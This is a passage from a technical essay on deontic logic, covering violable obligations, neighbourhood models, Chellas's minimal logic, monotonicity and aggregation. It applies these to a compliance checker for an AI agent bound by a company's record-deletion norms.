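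*Two dimensional Standard Deontic Logic* (2012), by de Boer and colleagues, examines the Jones–Pörn system in detail. Libal and Pascucci take a remedy from it, which is to require that φ be false in every sub-ideal world. The definition becomes Oφ∧B¬φ. Hansson's formula is then no longer provable, since Mark might burn the letter in some sub-ideal worlds. But if every obligation fails in every sub-ideal world, an agent can't break one rule without breaking all the others. Libal and Pascucci find this implausible. They reinterpret the sub-ideal worlds as "awful" worlds, where everyone breaks every rule, and allow the actual world to be neither ideal nor awful.

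This fix is too strong even for the deletion example. Suppose the company requires the agent to delete the records if there is approval (a→d) and not to delete them otherwise (d→a). The agent breaks the first rule if it has approval but does not delete the records, and the second if it deletes them without approval. No world contains both violations, so there can be no awful world, and the revised definition cannot make both rules obligatory. The original definition allows both obligations because each rule can fail in a different sub-ideal world.

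In 1996, Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot raised another criticism, about duties that arise from a breach. Suppose the agent has deleted records without approval and now ought to send a report. Ought(d→a) and Ought s are both true, so in every ideal world d→a and s are both true, and the agent reports a breach that it hasn't committed. Kjos-Hanssen (2016) discusses this result, usually called the "pragmatic oddity", in *Models of the Chisholm set*, an English translation of a student paper from 1996.

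Libal and Pascucci avoid the oddity by treating the main norm as one that holds in ideal circumstances but needn't hold in the actual ones. They apply this to a Portuguese transport company's rules, which say that passengers should have a ticket ready before boarding and must otherwise buy one immediately after boarding. For a passenger without a ticket, their logic yields an actual obligation to buy one, but no actual obligation to have had one ready. This is a serious drawback for detecting violations, because the norm no longer holds in the situation where someone breaks it. Their program therefore has to count a violation whenever something that is obligatory only in ideal circumstances fails to happen.

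### Adding the possibility of violation

The most direct repair is to keep the ordinary operator O and define a new one:

O\*φ = Oφ ∧ ◊¬φ.

*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) uses this definition for the obligations of individual agents, in code for a computer proof system. The other two repairs are instances of the same idea. Anderson's definition with the contingency clause is □(¬φ→V)∧◊¬φ, which has the same form. For Jones and Pörn's definition, let □φ mean that φ holds in all ideal and all sub-ideal worlds. If φ holds in all ideal worlds, then ◊¬φ is true exactly when φ fails in some sub-ideal world. So Oφ∧¬Bφ is equivalent to Oφ∧◊¬φ.

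The violability axiom holds for O\* by definition. A logical truth is never obligatory under O\*, and if ◊ ranges over what the database's interface allows, neither is anything that a working signature check guarantees.

Several useful principles of SDL survive the change:

- Replacement of equivalents: if φ and ψ are provably equivalent, so are O\*φ and O\*ψ. The two formulas are true in the same ideal worlds and false in the same open ones.
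- Consistency: O\*φ and O\*¬φ are never both true. If they were, Oφ and O¬φ would be too, and axiom D excludes that.
- Aggregation: O\*φ and O\*ψ together imply O\*(φ∧ψ). If φ and ψ are both true in every ideal world, so is φ∧ψ. If φ is false in some open situation, φ∧ψ is false there as well.
- Axiom K: O\*(φ→ψ) and O\*φ together imply O\*ψ. The ordinary axiom K gives Oψ. Since φ→ψ can be false, there is an open situation where φ is true and ψ is false, so ψ can be false.

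These proofs don't depend on any connection between the ideal worlds and the open ones. Necessitation fails because ⊤ is never false, which makes O\*⊤ a contradiction. Monotonicity also fails, because O\*(d→a) can be true while O\*⊤ cannot.

The failure also extends to contingent facts that are already settled. Suppose the manager has refused approval in every open world and every ideal world. The agent can still delete the records, but doesn't in any ideal world. Both O¬d and O¬a are then true in SDL. O\*¬d is also true, because the agent could still delete the records, but O\*¬a is false, because approval is no longer possible.

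But O\*(¬d∧¬a) is also true, since ¬d∧¬a would be false if the agent deleted the records. So the agent ought to see to it that it doesn't delete the records and there is no approval, even though it has no obligation concerning approval alone. Kjos-Hanssen notices the same result in a system that José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed in 1996, which also requires that it be possible to violate an actual duty. If war is inevitable and someone has a duty to see that old ladies get help crossing the street, then in this system they also have a duty to see that there is war and that old ladies get help. This is odd but mostly harmless, because it doesn't imply a separate duty to see that there is war.

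What remains of monotonicity is a restricted rule. If φ→ψ is a theorem, then so is

(O\*φ ∧ ◊¬ψ) → O\*ψ.

If φ entails ψ, then O\*φ implies O\*ψ whenever ψ can be false. O\*φ includes Oφ, which implies Oψ by the monotonicity of SDL, and O\*ψ additionally requires only ◊¬ψ. Hansson's formula is a special case, because if φ and ψ are both false in the actual situation, φ∨ψ can be false. In the deletion example, O\*(d→a) implies O\*((d→a)∨s) if the agent could delete without approval and send no report. An agent that deletes without approval and then sends a report breaks the original norm but satisfies the derived one. Requiring violability doesn't exclude such conclusions, so whether to accept them is a separate question.

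If we define permission from O\* in the usual way, as ¬O\*¬φ, then whatever is impossible becomes permitted. While the signature check works, O\*¬(d∧¬a) is false, so the agent would be permitted to delete without approval. If someone copied that permission into the agent's instructions and the check later failed, the agent could delete without approval and its instructions would allow it. Defining permission from the original O is safer, because P(d∧¬a) is then false whether or not the check works. Libal and Pascucci also reject the usual definition of permission for their own operator because they consider it too weak, and they define permission separately.

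O\* is therefore a non-normal operator, although a normal logic underlies it. No accessibility relation can define it, because every such relation makes ⊤ obligatory. Contingency is similar: normal modal logic expresses "it is contingent that φ" as ◊φ∧◊¬φ, and necessitation fails for it too. So normal modal logic can express violable obligations, but only with a compound formula. Carmo and Jones instead put the requirement that an obligation be violable into their operator's truth condition. Their models list which propositions are obligatory in which contexts, much as neighbourhood models do. Kjos-Hanssen points out that their operator supports aggregation but not the step from a duty to do two things to a duty to do each.

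The compound formula is convenient for someone building a checker because it's only an abbreviation, so a program can expand it and pass the result to existing software. Libal and Pascucci did this with the stricter definition, Oφ∧B¬φ. They translated part of the United Nations convention on international sales contracts into 18 formulas and used a theorem prover for normal modal logics to answer questions about them. One question was whether a seller breaks the convention if the contract calls for carriage of the goods but the seller leaves them at its own place of business. The prover derived a violation, and each question took about a second on a laptop.

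### Can O⊤ stay?

The repairs may seem excessive, since no one would write O⊤ into a list of rules. McNamara's *Deontic Logic* cites Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen, who argued in 1971 that there is little reason to worry about O⊤ because nobody can fail to fulfil it. McNamara replies that it is doubtful anyone can bring ⊤ about, and so equally doubtful anyone can fulfil an obligation to do so.

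For a checker, however, Føllesdal and Hilpinen's point can be made exact. A violation requires φ to be false in the actual situation, which is always open, so ◊¬φ is true whenever a violation occurs. It follows that

Oφ ∧ ¬φ is equivalent to O\*φ ∧ ¬φ.

A checker using SDL will therefore find the same violations in any log as one using O\*, so including O⊤ causes no false alarms or missed violations.

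The difference affects other reports. In SDL, a list of the norms in force includes norms that cannot be violated, and these inflate the score if the company asks what share of its obligations the agent met. For both the list and the score, the checker can reason with O and discard each Oφ for which ◊¬φ is false before printing the results. The remaining obligations are the O\* obligations, so the filter gives the same result as the defined operator.

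A checker has to derive the consequences of all the norms before it filters out those that can't be violated. Suppose a customer has asked for the records to be deleted, so that Od holds alongside O(d→a), the norm that deletion requires the manager's approval. While the signature check is working, O(d→a) can't be violated. Together with Od, however, it gives Oa by axiom K, so there ought to be approval. The manager may never give it, so Oa can be violated and belongs in the report. A checker that discarded O(d→a) at the start would be left with only Od and couldn't derive Oa.

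## How do neighbourhood models represent obligations?

A relational model makes ⊤ obligatory at every world, whatever its accessibility relation, so no relation can define O\*. Neighbourhood models replace the relation with a list, for each world, of the propositions that are obligatory there, and this list can omit ⊤. Dana Scott and Richard Montague independently developed these models around 1970 as a semantics for modal logic in general.

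### The model and the logic E

In a neighbourhood model, a proposition is a set of worlds, namely the worlds where it is true. The model has three parts. W is a non-empty set of worlds, and V fixes which letters are true in which world, as before. The new part is N, a function that gives each world w a list N(w) of sets of worlds. Logicians call the sets in N(w) the neighbourhoods of w, a term from topology. Here they are the propositions that ought to be true according to the norms at w. If [φ] is the set of worlds where φ is true, the truth condition for obligation is

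Oφ is true at w if and only if [φ] is in N(w).

Since Pφ is ¬O¬φ, φ is permitted at w if [¬φ] is not in N(w).

An obligation is violated at w when N(w) includes a set that does not contain w, because some proposition is then obligatory at w but false there. The unwanted axiom Oφ → φ corresponds to the condition that every set in N(w) contains w (Dalmonte, Lellmann and colleagues, 2020, *Hypersequent calculi for non-normal modal and deontic logics*). Any model of a broken norm fails this condition.

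With no conditions on N, the models yield a very weak logic called E. It consists of classical propositional logic and a single rule for obligation, RE: if φ and ψ are provably equivalent, then so are Oφ and Oψ. The rule holds because equivalent formulas are true in the same worlds and so correspond to the same set of worlds. For example, "if you delete, have approval" (d→a) is equivalent to "if you have no approval, don't delete" (¬a→¬d), so if either is obligatory, both are.

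Even RE has consequences that may be unwelcome. People often take "you may do A or B" to permit each of the two. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* shows that no neighbourhood model can accommodate this as a general principle. "The agent deletes the records" is equivalent to "the agent deletes the records and emails them to a stranger, or deletes the records and doesn't email them". By RE, permission for one is permission for the other, so under the principle an agent that may delete the records may also delete them and email them to a stranger. Keeping the principle requires propositions that are more fine-grained than sets of worlds.

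Adding conditions on N(w) produces stronger logics. The table lists the main conditions, where X and Y are any sets of worlds and ∅ is the empty set, the proposition that is true at no world.

| Principle | Formula | Condition on N(w) |
|---|---|---|
| M (monotonicity) | O(φ∧ψ) → Oφ | if X is in N(w), so is every set that includes X |
| C (aggregation) | Oφ∧Oψ → O(φ∧ψ) | if X and Y are in N(w), so is their intersection |
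| N (necessitation) | O⊤ | W is in N(w) |
| No impossible obligation | ¬O⊥ | ∅ is not in N(w) |
| No conflict | ¬(Oφ∧O¬φ) | N(w) never contains both X and its complement |

Axiom N is unrelated to the function N. Axiom M is equivalent to the monotonicity rule of the previous section. If φ implies ψ, then φ is equivalent to φ∧ψ, so Oφ implies O(φ∧ψ) by RE, which implies Oψ by M. Adding M, C and N to E gives K, the smallest normal modal logic. Orlandelli (2019), in *Sequent Calculi and Interpolation for Non-Normal Modal and Deontic Logics*, reports that E with any selection of these axioms proves exactly the formulas valid in the models that meet the matching conditions.

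The last two rows of the table, ¬O⊥ and the no-conflict principle, are equivalent in SDL, so one axiom, D, covers both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* warn against confusing them, since ¬O⊥ rules out a single contradictory duty but not two duties that conflict with each other. In E, neither principle implies the other. According to Orlandelli, ¬O⊥ implies the no-conflict principle if C is added, and the converse holds if M or N is added.

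The no-conflict condition forbids N(w) to contain both ∅ and its complement, W. If W is never in N(w), the condition doesn't exclude ∅, which would make the impossible obligatory. A designer who keeps W out of N(w), so that O⊤ is never true, and doesn't adopt M therefore has to ban impossible obligations separately.

### From ideal worlds to lists

Any relational model can be rewritten as a neighbourhood model. Let ideal(w) be the set of worlds v such that wRv, and let N(w) be the set of all supersets of ideal(w). In the relational model, Oφ is true at w exactly when φ is true in every world in ideal(w), which means that [φ] is a superset of ideal(w). By the definition of N, this holds exactly when [φ] is in N(w), which is the condition for Oφ to be true at w in the neighbourhood model. The two models therefore agree on every formula.

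The resulting list always meets the conditions for M, C and N. For M, any set that includes a set on the list also includes ideal(w). For C, if two sets include ideal(w), so does their intersection. For N, W includes ideal(w). If R is serial, ideal(w) is not empty, so ∅ is not on the list.

The translation also works in reverse for finite models. If N(w) meets all three conditions, the intersection of all its members is also a member and can serve as ideal(w). A relational model is thus a neighbourhood model in which each N(w) consists of a smallest set and all its supersets. If k of the n worlds are ideal, N(w) has 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ members.

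A neighbourhood model gives each world a list of the propositions that are obligatory there, and this list can contain a company's norms and nothing else. Standard deontic logic (SDL) instead merges all the company's norms into one set of ideal worlds and counts everything true throughout that set as obligatory, including propositions the company never wrote as norms.

### Two violability conditions

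The violability principle in its weaker version excludes duties to make a logical truth true. The condition for it is

W is not in N(w).

This condition is the opposite of the one for axiom N, and it makes ¬O⊤ valid. Any theorem φ is equivalent to ⊤, so RE gives ¬Oφ as well.

The stronger version is the axiom Oφ → ◊¬φ. To interpret ◊, the model needs a further component, open(w), the set of situations open at w. The condition is then

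no set in N(w) includes the whole of open(w).

Every proposition on the list is false in at least one open situation. This condition implies the weaker one, because W includes open(w).

Gabbay and Schlechta (2008), in *A semantics for obligations*, also treat obligations as sets of situations, and they require a derived obligation to be neither empty nor the whole universe of situations. This requirement combines the weaker violability condition with the ban on ∅. They call it easy to satisfy and not very important from an algebraic point of view. It is easy for them to satisfy because they reject the closure of obligations under logical weakening. If we accept that closure, the requirement can be met only when there are no obligations at all. If N(w) is closed under supersets and contains any set X, it also contains W, which the requirement forbids, so N(w) must be empty. This is the semantic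 counterpart of the clash between monotonicity and the violability rule.

Dalmonte and colleagues describe relational models for logics with M and C but not necessitation. These models, which go back to Saul Kripke, contain "non-normal" worlds, where every formula of the form Oφ is false. At the other worlds, obligation works as in any relational model, and O⊤ is true. If O⊤ must be false everywhere, then every world is non-normal, so nothing is obligatory in these models either.

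### The deletion norm in four worlds

Worlds 1 to 4 are the four worlds of the running example, in the order of the first table. The agent deletes in worlds 1 and 2, and it has approval in worlds 1 and 3. A set can include or exclude each world, so there are 2⁴ = 16 sets of worlds, and each set is a proposition. The formula d→a is true in worlds 1, 3 and 4, so it corresponds to the set {1,3,4}. If this is the only norm the company has issued, then N(w) contains only {1,3,4} at every world w.

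O(d→a) is true at all four worlds, and O is false of the other fifteen propositions, including ¬d ({3,4}), a ({1,3}) and ⊤ ({1,2,3,4}). The agent violates the norm only at world 2, the one world outside {1,3,4}, and the norm still holds there. The norm meets the weaker violability condition because W is not on the list. If the database accepts unapproved delete commands, all four worlds are open, and the norm also meets the stronger condition because {1,3,4} leaves out world 2. If a working signature check closes off world 2, the norm fails the stronger condition.

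The results for permission are odder. A proposition is permitted unless its complement is on the list. The list contains only {1,3,4}, the complement of {2}, so P(d∧¬a) is false, as it should be. The other fifteen propositions are all permitted, including the contradiction d∧¬d, because its complement W is not on the list.

Closing the list under supersets adds only W, since no other set outside the list includes {1,3,4}. Adding W creates the obligation O⊤. The translation from SDL produces this same longer list when worlds 1, 3 and 4 are ideal, so for this norm SDL differs from the company's own list only by including W. If all four worlds are open, O\* removes W and restores the original list.

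The match is less close in bigger models. Adding the letter s ("the agent sends a report") gives eight worlds, and d→a is false in two of them. Four sets of worlds now include [d→a], counting [d→a] itself, so closure adds (d→a)∨s, (d→a)∨¬s and ⊤. If every world is open, O\* removes only ⊤ and keeps both disjunctions, which are not in a list that contains only the company's norm.

Exact lists also separate a ban from the conditional rules that SDL derives from it. In SDL, a ban on deletion, O¬d, implies both O(d→a), that any deletion must have approval, and O(d→¬a), that any deletion must lack it. Both conditionals are true in every ideal world because no ideal world contains a deletion. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* objects to such inferences because a formula that follows from a ban seems a poor translation of a conditional rule. If the list contains only [¬d], which is {3,4}, neither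 conditional obligation is on it. So if one company bans deletion and another requires approval for it, neither company's list contains the other's rule.

All of this depends on reading the list strictly. In *Which Semantics for Neighbourhood Semantics?*, Areces and Figueira distinguish this strict reading from a loose one that also appears in the literature. On the loose reading, Oφ is true at w if [φ] includes some set in N(w), even if [φ] is not itself in N(w). They compare the two technically and find that the loose one has the more elegant theory of when two models are equivalent. But the loose reading builds in closure under supersets, so if {1,3,4} were the only set on the list, O⊤ would be true even though W is not on it. Anyone reusing existing software for neighbourhood models should check which reading it uses.

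### Chellas's minimal deontic logic

The best-known deontic logic based on these models is the minimal deontic logic of the American logician Brian Chellas. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) presents it as requiring that ∅ is not in N(w) and that N(w) is closed under supersets. Axiomatically, it is the logic E with M and ¬O⊥ added, but without C.

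The absence of C is what lets the logic tolerate conflicts. Suppose a customer has a right to have the records deleted, so that Od holds, while a court has ordered the company to preserve them, so that O¬d holds too. In the four-world model, [d] is {1,2} and [¬d] is {3,4}. How many propositions become obligatory depends on which closure conditions the list must meet:

| Closure of the list | Obligatory propositions, out of 16 | What the closure adds |
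|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | nothing |
| under intersections (C) | 3 | ⊥ |
| under supersets (M) | 7 | d∨a, d∨¬a, ¬d∨a, ¬d∨¬a and ⊤ |
| under both | 16 | everything else |

With both closures, the intersection of the two sets, ∅, is on the list. Every set includes ∅, so every set is on the list too, and the agent ought to do everything. Chellas's logic, in the third row, does not require the intersection to be on the list, so the ban on ∅ holds. The agent has two duties that it cannot fulfil together, but none of its duties is impossible on its own. It has seven obligations although only two were issued, and each of the other five follows from one of those two.

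The ⊤ in that row shows where the logic fails the violability principle. Chellas's conditions don't make O⊤ a theorem, because a world with an empty list satisfies them. But once a company issues a single norm, closure under supersets adds W. The logic bans the duty that no one can fulfil and lets in the duty that no one can break. Dalmonte and colleagues report that deontic logicians regard a slightly stronger system, with axiom N added, as a meaningful minimal deontic logic, and that system contains O⊤ outright. (Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid the issue in their own logic, a fragment of Chellas's in which no one can write an obligation about a compound such as d∨¬d.)

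A logic that tolerates conflicts also has to handle those that involve more than two norms. In an example from Dalmonte and colleagues, someone waiting for an urgent call must keep a phone on, must attend a child's school play, and must not have a phone on in the audience. Any two of these duties are compatible, but the three together are not. The agent can face the same problem if a customer asks for deletion (Od), deletion requires approval (O(d→a)), and an audit has suspended all approvals (O¬a). The no-conflict principle doesn't rule this out, because no duty here is the negation of another. C would combine the three into O⊥. Without C, a designer who wants to exclude such codes needs a separate rule for each n, stating that n jointly impossible propositions are never all obligatory.

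### How hard is the reasoning?

Someone who maintains a code of norms will want software that can check, for example, whether a proposed rule already follows from the existing ones. Weaker logics can make this easier. In *On the complexity of epistemic reasoning*, Vardi (1989) studied how hard it is to decide whether a formula is true at some world of some neighbourhood model. The operator in these models means "the agent knows that", and Vardi considered various assumptions about how well the agent reasons. The results carry over to obligation because they depend on the form of the axioms rather than the operator's meaning.

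Vardi found that the problem is always in NP or PSPACE. In an NP problem, such as satisfiability in ordinary propositional logic, a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, possibly over a very long time. The problem moves from NP to PSPACE when the logic allows separate items of knowledge to be combined, as axiom C does for obligations.

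Dalmonte and colleagues show why C can make automated reasoning harder. With C, a program may have to consider a separate combined obligation for every subset of the norms, and twenty norms have more than a million subsets. Without C, it can consider the norms one at a time or, for a rule against conflicts, in small groups of fixed size. They also prove that, without C, any formula that is true in some model is true in one whose size grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. In normal modal logic, some formulas require exponentially large models.

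These are worst-case results, and they shouldn't settle the choice of logic for a short code of norms. Libal and Pascucci's prover processed its queries quickly even though it uses normal modal logics, which are a harder class in theory. Memory is not an obstacle either, because Orlandelli's proof procedure, which covers logics with and without C, needs only memory proportional to n log n for a formula of length n.

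### Proofs that return counterexamples

When a proposed norm does not follow from the existing ones, the method of Dalmonte and colleagues produces a countermodel, a situation in which the existing norms hold and the proposed one does not. This is more useful to the person maintaining the code than a bare "no". The method works with a hypersequent, a collection of partial descriptions of worlds. Each description has formulas that are true in that world on the left and formulas that are false in it on the right. The program starts by assuming that the conjecture is false in some world and adds whatever this assumption implies. If every way of continuing leads to a contradiction, the conjecture is a theorem. If one way ends without a contradiction and nothing remains to add, its descriptions are the worlds of a countermodel.

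Their first example is axiom M in the logic E. In the letters used here, the conjecture is O(s∧a) → Os: if the agent ought to send a report and have approval, then it ought to send a report. The search goes as follows:

1. Assume a world 1 where O(s∧a) is true and Os is false.
2. The propositions s∧a and s must then differ, since otherwise RE would make both obligatory. So there is a world where one is true and the other false.
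3. It cannot be a world where s∧a is true and s is false.
4. It must therefore be a world 2 where s is true and s∧a is false, which means that a is false. No contradiction arises, and the search stops.

In the resulting model, s is true only in world 2 and a is true in no world. The proposition s∧a is therefore ∅, which is the only member of N(1). The proposition s is {2}, which is not in N(1). So at world 1, O(s∧a) is true and Os is false.

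This countermodel makes an impossible proposition obligatory, since no world contains both a report and approval. If the user adds the principle ¬O⊥, the corresponding rule requires a world where s∧a is true. The search then adds world 3 with both, so N(1) contains only {3}, and s is true in {2,3}. The conjecture still fails, but the reason is more realistic, because the company has required the report and the approval together and E doesn't let us derive a separate obligation for each.

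A failed search usually leaves some facts about the worlds undecided, so the program can't always tell which set a formula picks out. Dalmonte and colleagues therefore first build a model whose lists contain pairs of sets. In each pair, one set contains worlds where the obligatory proposition must be true, and the other contains worlds where it must be false. They then convert this model into an ordinary neighbourhood model. For logics with C, one version of the method reads a countermodel directly off a single failed search but can use exponential space, while another stays within the best possible memory bound but doesn't give countermodels directly.

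None of their calculi has a rule for ¬O⊤, so a user who wants violable obligations has to supply it. If no O occurs inside another O, the user can check whether ¬O⊤ → φ, rather than φ, is provable in E. Only the list at one world matters for such formulas, so the lists at all other worlds in a countermodel can be empty, and the countermodel then meets the weaker violability condition at every world. The stronger condition also needs the operator ◊, which their language doesn't include.

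### Does a list explain anything?

A common complaint about neighbourhood models is that they repeat the axioms in another notation. For example, saying that O(φ∧ψ) implies Oφ because N(w) is closed under supersets only restates the principle. *Non-iterative Modal Logics are Coalgebraic* (2020) observes that logicians often develop recent deontic logics mostly from axioms, leaving neighbourhood semantics as the only semantics available. A neighbourhood model lists the obligatory sets of situations without explaining what distinguishes a good set from a bad one, which *Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) treats as the real semantic problem about obligations.

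Other models show more about why a proposition is obligatory. In SDL, it is obligatory because it is true in all ideal worlds. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (Goble 2003) ranks worlds by comparative value and doesn't require any of them to be best. If the ranking is reflexive and transitive and any two worlds are comparable, the result is SDL. If the ranking can be any relation, the result is a weaker logic that allows conflicting obligations, which come from how the worlds compare. *Reason-based Deontic Logic* (Giordani 2020) combines relational and neighbourhood models to represent obligations as grounded in reasons, so that reasons can conflict without the obligations they support conflicting.

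The complaint that neighbourhood models only list obligations, without explaining them, is strong if the subject is morality, where we want to know what makes an act obligatory. It is much weaker for an AI agent under a company's rules. There, O(d→a) is true because the company issued the rule, and a written code of norms is itself a list of obligations. The company presumably has reasons for the rule, but a checker doesn't need them to find out whether the agent broke it. A separate theory can explain how an entry got onto the list. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) connects formal argumentation to a deontic logic with neighbourhood models, in which obligations concern only single letters and their negations.

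For a written code, it is also natural to derive the ranking of worlds from the list of obligations, instead of the reverse. Gabbay and Schlechta note that a set of obligations gives an ordering of situations, in which one is better than another if it satisfies more of them, and they use such orderings to define which further obligations follow. Suppose the company requires a report after every task, Os, as well as approval for every deletion, O(d→a). An agent that deletes without approval breaks one norm if it sends a report and two if it does not, so the situation in which it reports is better.

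Counting violated obligations in SDL does not reveal this difference. In the eight-world model, three worlds satisfy both norms. If these are the ideal worlds, every set of worlds that contains all three is an obligatory proposition, and there are 2⁵ = 32 such sets. Each non-ideal world lies outside exactly half of them, so both agents violate sixteen obligations.

The list N(w) doesn't preserve everything in the code, because it contains sets of worlds rather than sentences. If the security and legal teams each write the same deletion rule in different words, the model has one entry for both, and an unapproved deletion counts as one violation. The right count depends on the company, which might want to notify both teams. To do that, a checker needs to record which clauses produced each set.

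## Which inferences between obligations should remain valid?

Without rules of inference, almost nothing follows from the norms that a company has issued. These rules add further obligations, some useful and some absurd. The violability principle forces a choice among the rules, because accepting full monotonicity while denying O⊤ leaves nothing obligatory. The right choice also depends on how the conclusions will be used, since an inference that is harmless in a search for violations can be dangerous when its conclusion is given to an agent as an instruction.

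### Monotonicity

Monotonicity lets us infer Oψ from Oφ whenever φ implies ψ, and people often rely on it. If Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song, then Jones ought to tell a joke. Lou Goble uses this example in a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty et al., eds., 2013). In *On Tautology and Obligation*, Hodge objects that without monotonicity we could no longer infer a duty to file taxes from a duty to pay them. But paying doesn't logically imply filing, since only the tax system connects the two. Goble therefore also gives a version for practical necessity, □(φ→ψ) → (Oφ→Oψ). When a background assumption has exceptions, the conclusion should have them too. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), an adult counts as employed, and so has to fill in a tax form, unless she is a university student.

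Software can use monotonicity to find conflicts between norms, as *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) proposes. Suppose one norm requires an agent to keep every customer record until December, and another requires it to delete one customer's record today. Neither norm is the negation of the other, so a program that compared them as written would miss the conflict. But deleting one record implies not keeping every record until December, so by monotonicity the agent also has a duty not to keep them all, which explicitly conflicts with the first norm.

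Ross's paradox is the standard counterexample to monotonicity. If someone ought to post a letter, then by monotonicity they ought to post it or burn it. McNamara's *Deontic Logic* points out that, oddly, burning the letter would fulfil the derived obligation, and anyone who fails to post the letter would violate that obligation by not burning it. Let e stand for "the agent emails the records to a stranger". The duty to send a report, Os, implies O(s∨e), and an agent that leaks the records instead of reporting fulfils this derived duty.

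Many logicians accept the inference from "post it" to "post it or burn it" and say it only sounds wrong. As Cariani explains in *Deontic Logic and Natural Language*, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood thinks "post it or burn it" is odd because the speaker could have said the more informative "post it". The linguist Kai von Fintel attributes the oddness to the word "or", which often seems to offer a choice. Cariani replies that "or" has this effect with every kind of "must", whereas Ross's puzzle is much weaker outside talk of duties. Few people would object to inferring "it must be in the drawer or on the desk" from "the letter must be in the drawer".

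In the conference proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues (2021), Avendaño-Mejía and Torres-Falcón instead separate what an authority has commanded from what would satisfy the command. Posting the letter satisfies both "post it" and "post it or burn it", but the authority commanded only the first. This distinction suits a written code, where the company can look up which norms it issued.

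Inferring an obligation to do one thing from an obligation to do two causes more practical trouble. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept a request for a book review and write it. But if he accepts, he won't write it, so Jackson denies that Procrastinate ought to accept. Now suppose an agent ought to back up the records and delete them, O(b∧d). Monotonicity implies that it ought to delete them, Od. If the backup fails, an agent that acts on Od alone destroys the only copy. Von Fintel defends monotonicity by noting that "he ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept" sounds like a contradiction, and Cariani concedes that critics of monotonicity have said little to explain why.

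The oldest counterexamples are medieval, such as Stephen Langton's observation that a man who visits his sick father must have a sick father, yet someone who wills the visit doesn't will the sickness. The *Handbook* restates the example with "ought" in place of "wills". A similar case for an AI agent is a duty to report an unapproved deletion that has taken place. Call such a report r. Since r implies d∧¬a, Or implies O(d∧¬a), a duty to delete without approval. The main mistake is formalizing the duty as Or, because even an agent that never deleted anything would violate it. The duty to report should depend on a breach having occurred.

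Monotonicity is safe for detecting violations. If φ implies ψ and ψ is false, then φ is also false, so an agent that violates a derived obligation has also violated the original. A checker that uses monotonicity can therefore never flag an agent that has complied with every issued norm. But it can credit an agent with fulfilling O(s∨e) or Od when the agent has violated the norm from which that obligation was derived. A compliance score should count only issued norms, and the agent should receive those norms in full, without their weaker consequences.

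### Two ways to restrict monotonicity

The smallest restriction that respects violability is the rule for O\*, which allows only conclusions that can be false. The rule blocks the inference from the deletion norm O(d→a) to O(d∨¬d), but no other inference that matters. It still allows Ross's inference from Os to O(s∨e), as well as those from O(b∧d) to Od and from Or to O(d∧¬a), since all three conclusions can be false. Hodge also requires the premise and conclusion to share some subject matter, but this doesn't block Ross's inference either, because s appears in both.

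Goble proposed a restriction with a different purpose, which is to let a logic cope with conflicting obligations. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, state it as follows. If φ→ψ is a theorem, then so is

Pφ → (Oφ → Oψ).

Here Pφ is ¬O¬φ, so the rule applies only when no obligation opposes φ. Suppose the company orders the agent to delete the records and send a report, O(d∧s). If no other obligation opposes this order, Os follows. Then a court orders the company to preserve the records, O¬d. If no obligation opposes the court's order, it implies O¬(d∧s), so d∧s is no longer permitted and Os no longer follows. The agent loses its separate duty to report, even though reporting wouldn't conflict with the court's order.

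The rule also requires the user to state by hand which obligations are unopposed. This is hard to know in a long code, and declaring φ permitted when O¬φ follows from the other norms makes the premises contradictory. Strasser and colleagues automate the step with adaptive logics, which treat each obligation as unopposed by default and withdraw conclusions when a conflict is found. On a code without conflicts, their logics yield exactly the same conclusions as SDL. They acknowledge some peculiar behaviour on codes with conflicts. In one of their logics, adding a separate order to delete the records, Od, to the example above restores the duty to report.

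Goble's restriction doesn't make room for violability. Every φ implies ⊤, so the rule gives Pφ → (Oφ → O⊤). If O⊤ is false, no obligation is unopposed, and a code without conflicts contains no obligations. A logic that wants both violable norms and tolerance of conflicts can impose both conditions:

(Oφ ∧ Pφ ∧ ◊¬ψ) → Oψ, whenever φ→ψ is a theorem.

### Aggregation

Aggregation combines Oφ and Oψ into O(φ∧ψ). Without it, an agent can't infer Oa from a customer's request, Od, and the deletion norm, O(¬d∨a). The philosopher John Horty used an argument of the same form against logics without aggregation. In his example, Smith ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, and he ought not to fight in the army, so he ought to do alternative service. Monotonicity alone can't produce this conclusion, because neither premise implies it by itself.

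The case against aggregation is that it helps rule out conflicts that do occur, such as the one between a customer's right to deletion and a court's preservation order. If Oφ and O¬φ are both true, aggregation gives O(φ∧¬φ), which is O⊥, so a logic with ¬O⊥ excludes every such pair. When circumstances alone make a larger set of norms jointly impossible to satisfy, the stronger principle Oφ→◊φ excludes that set in the same way. A logic that excludes these conflicts can't help the company deal with them.

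In 1962 the logician E. J. Lemmon suggested keeping aggregation and giving up "ought implies can". Conflicts between obligations are then consistent, but with monotonicity they cause deontic explosion, in which one conflict makes everything obligatory. Aggregation turns Od and O¬d into O(d∧¬d). Since a contradiction implies everything, monotonicity then gives Oe, a duty to email the records to a stranger. Requiring that conclusions can be false doesn't block this inference, since e would be false if the agent refrained from emailing the records, which it could do.

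An obvious repair is to combine only obligations that can be fulfilled together. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen considered this in 1973 and ran into a dilemma, which van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, set out step by step. From "honour your father or your mother" and "don't honour your mother", we want to infer "honour your father". These two obligations are compatible, so restricted aggregation combines them and monotonicity extracts the conclusion. But the same two rules also make the following derivation valid:

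1. Again, Od and O¬d.
2. By monotonicity, Od gives O(d∨e).
3. The agent could fulfil both O(d∨e) and O¬d by emailing the records without deleting them, so restricted aggregation gives O((d∨e)∧¬d).
4. By monotonicity, Oe.

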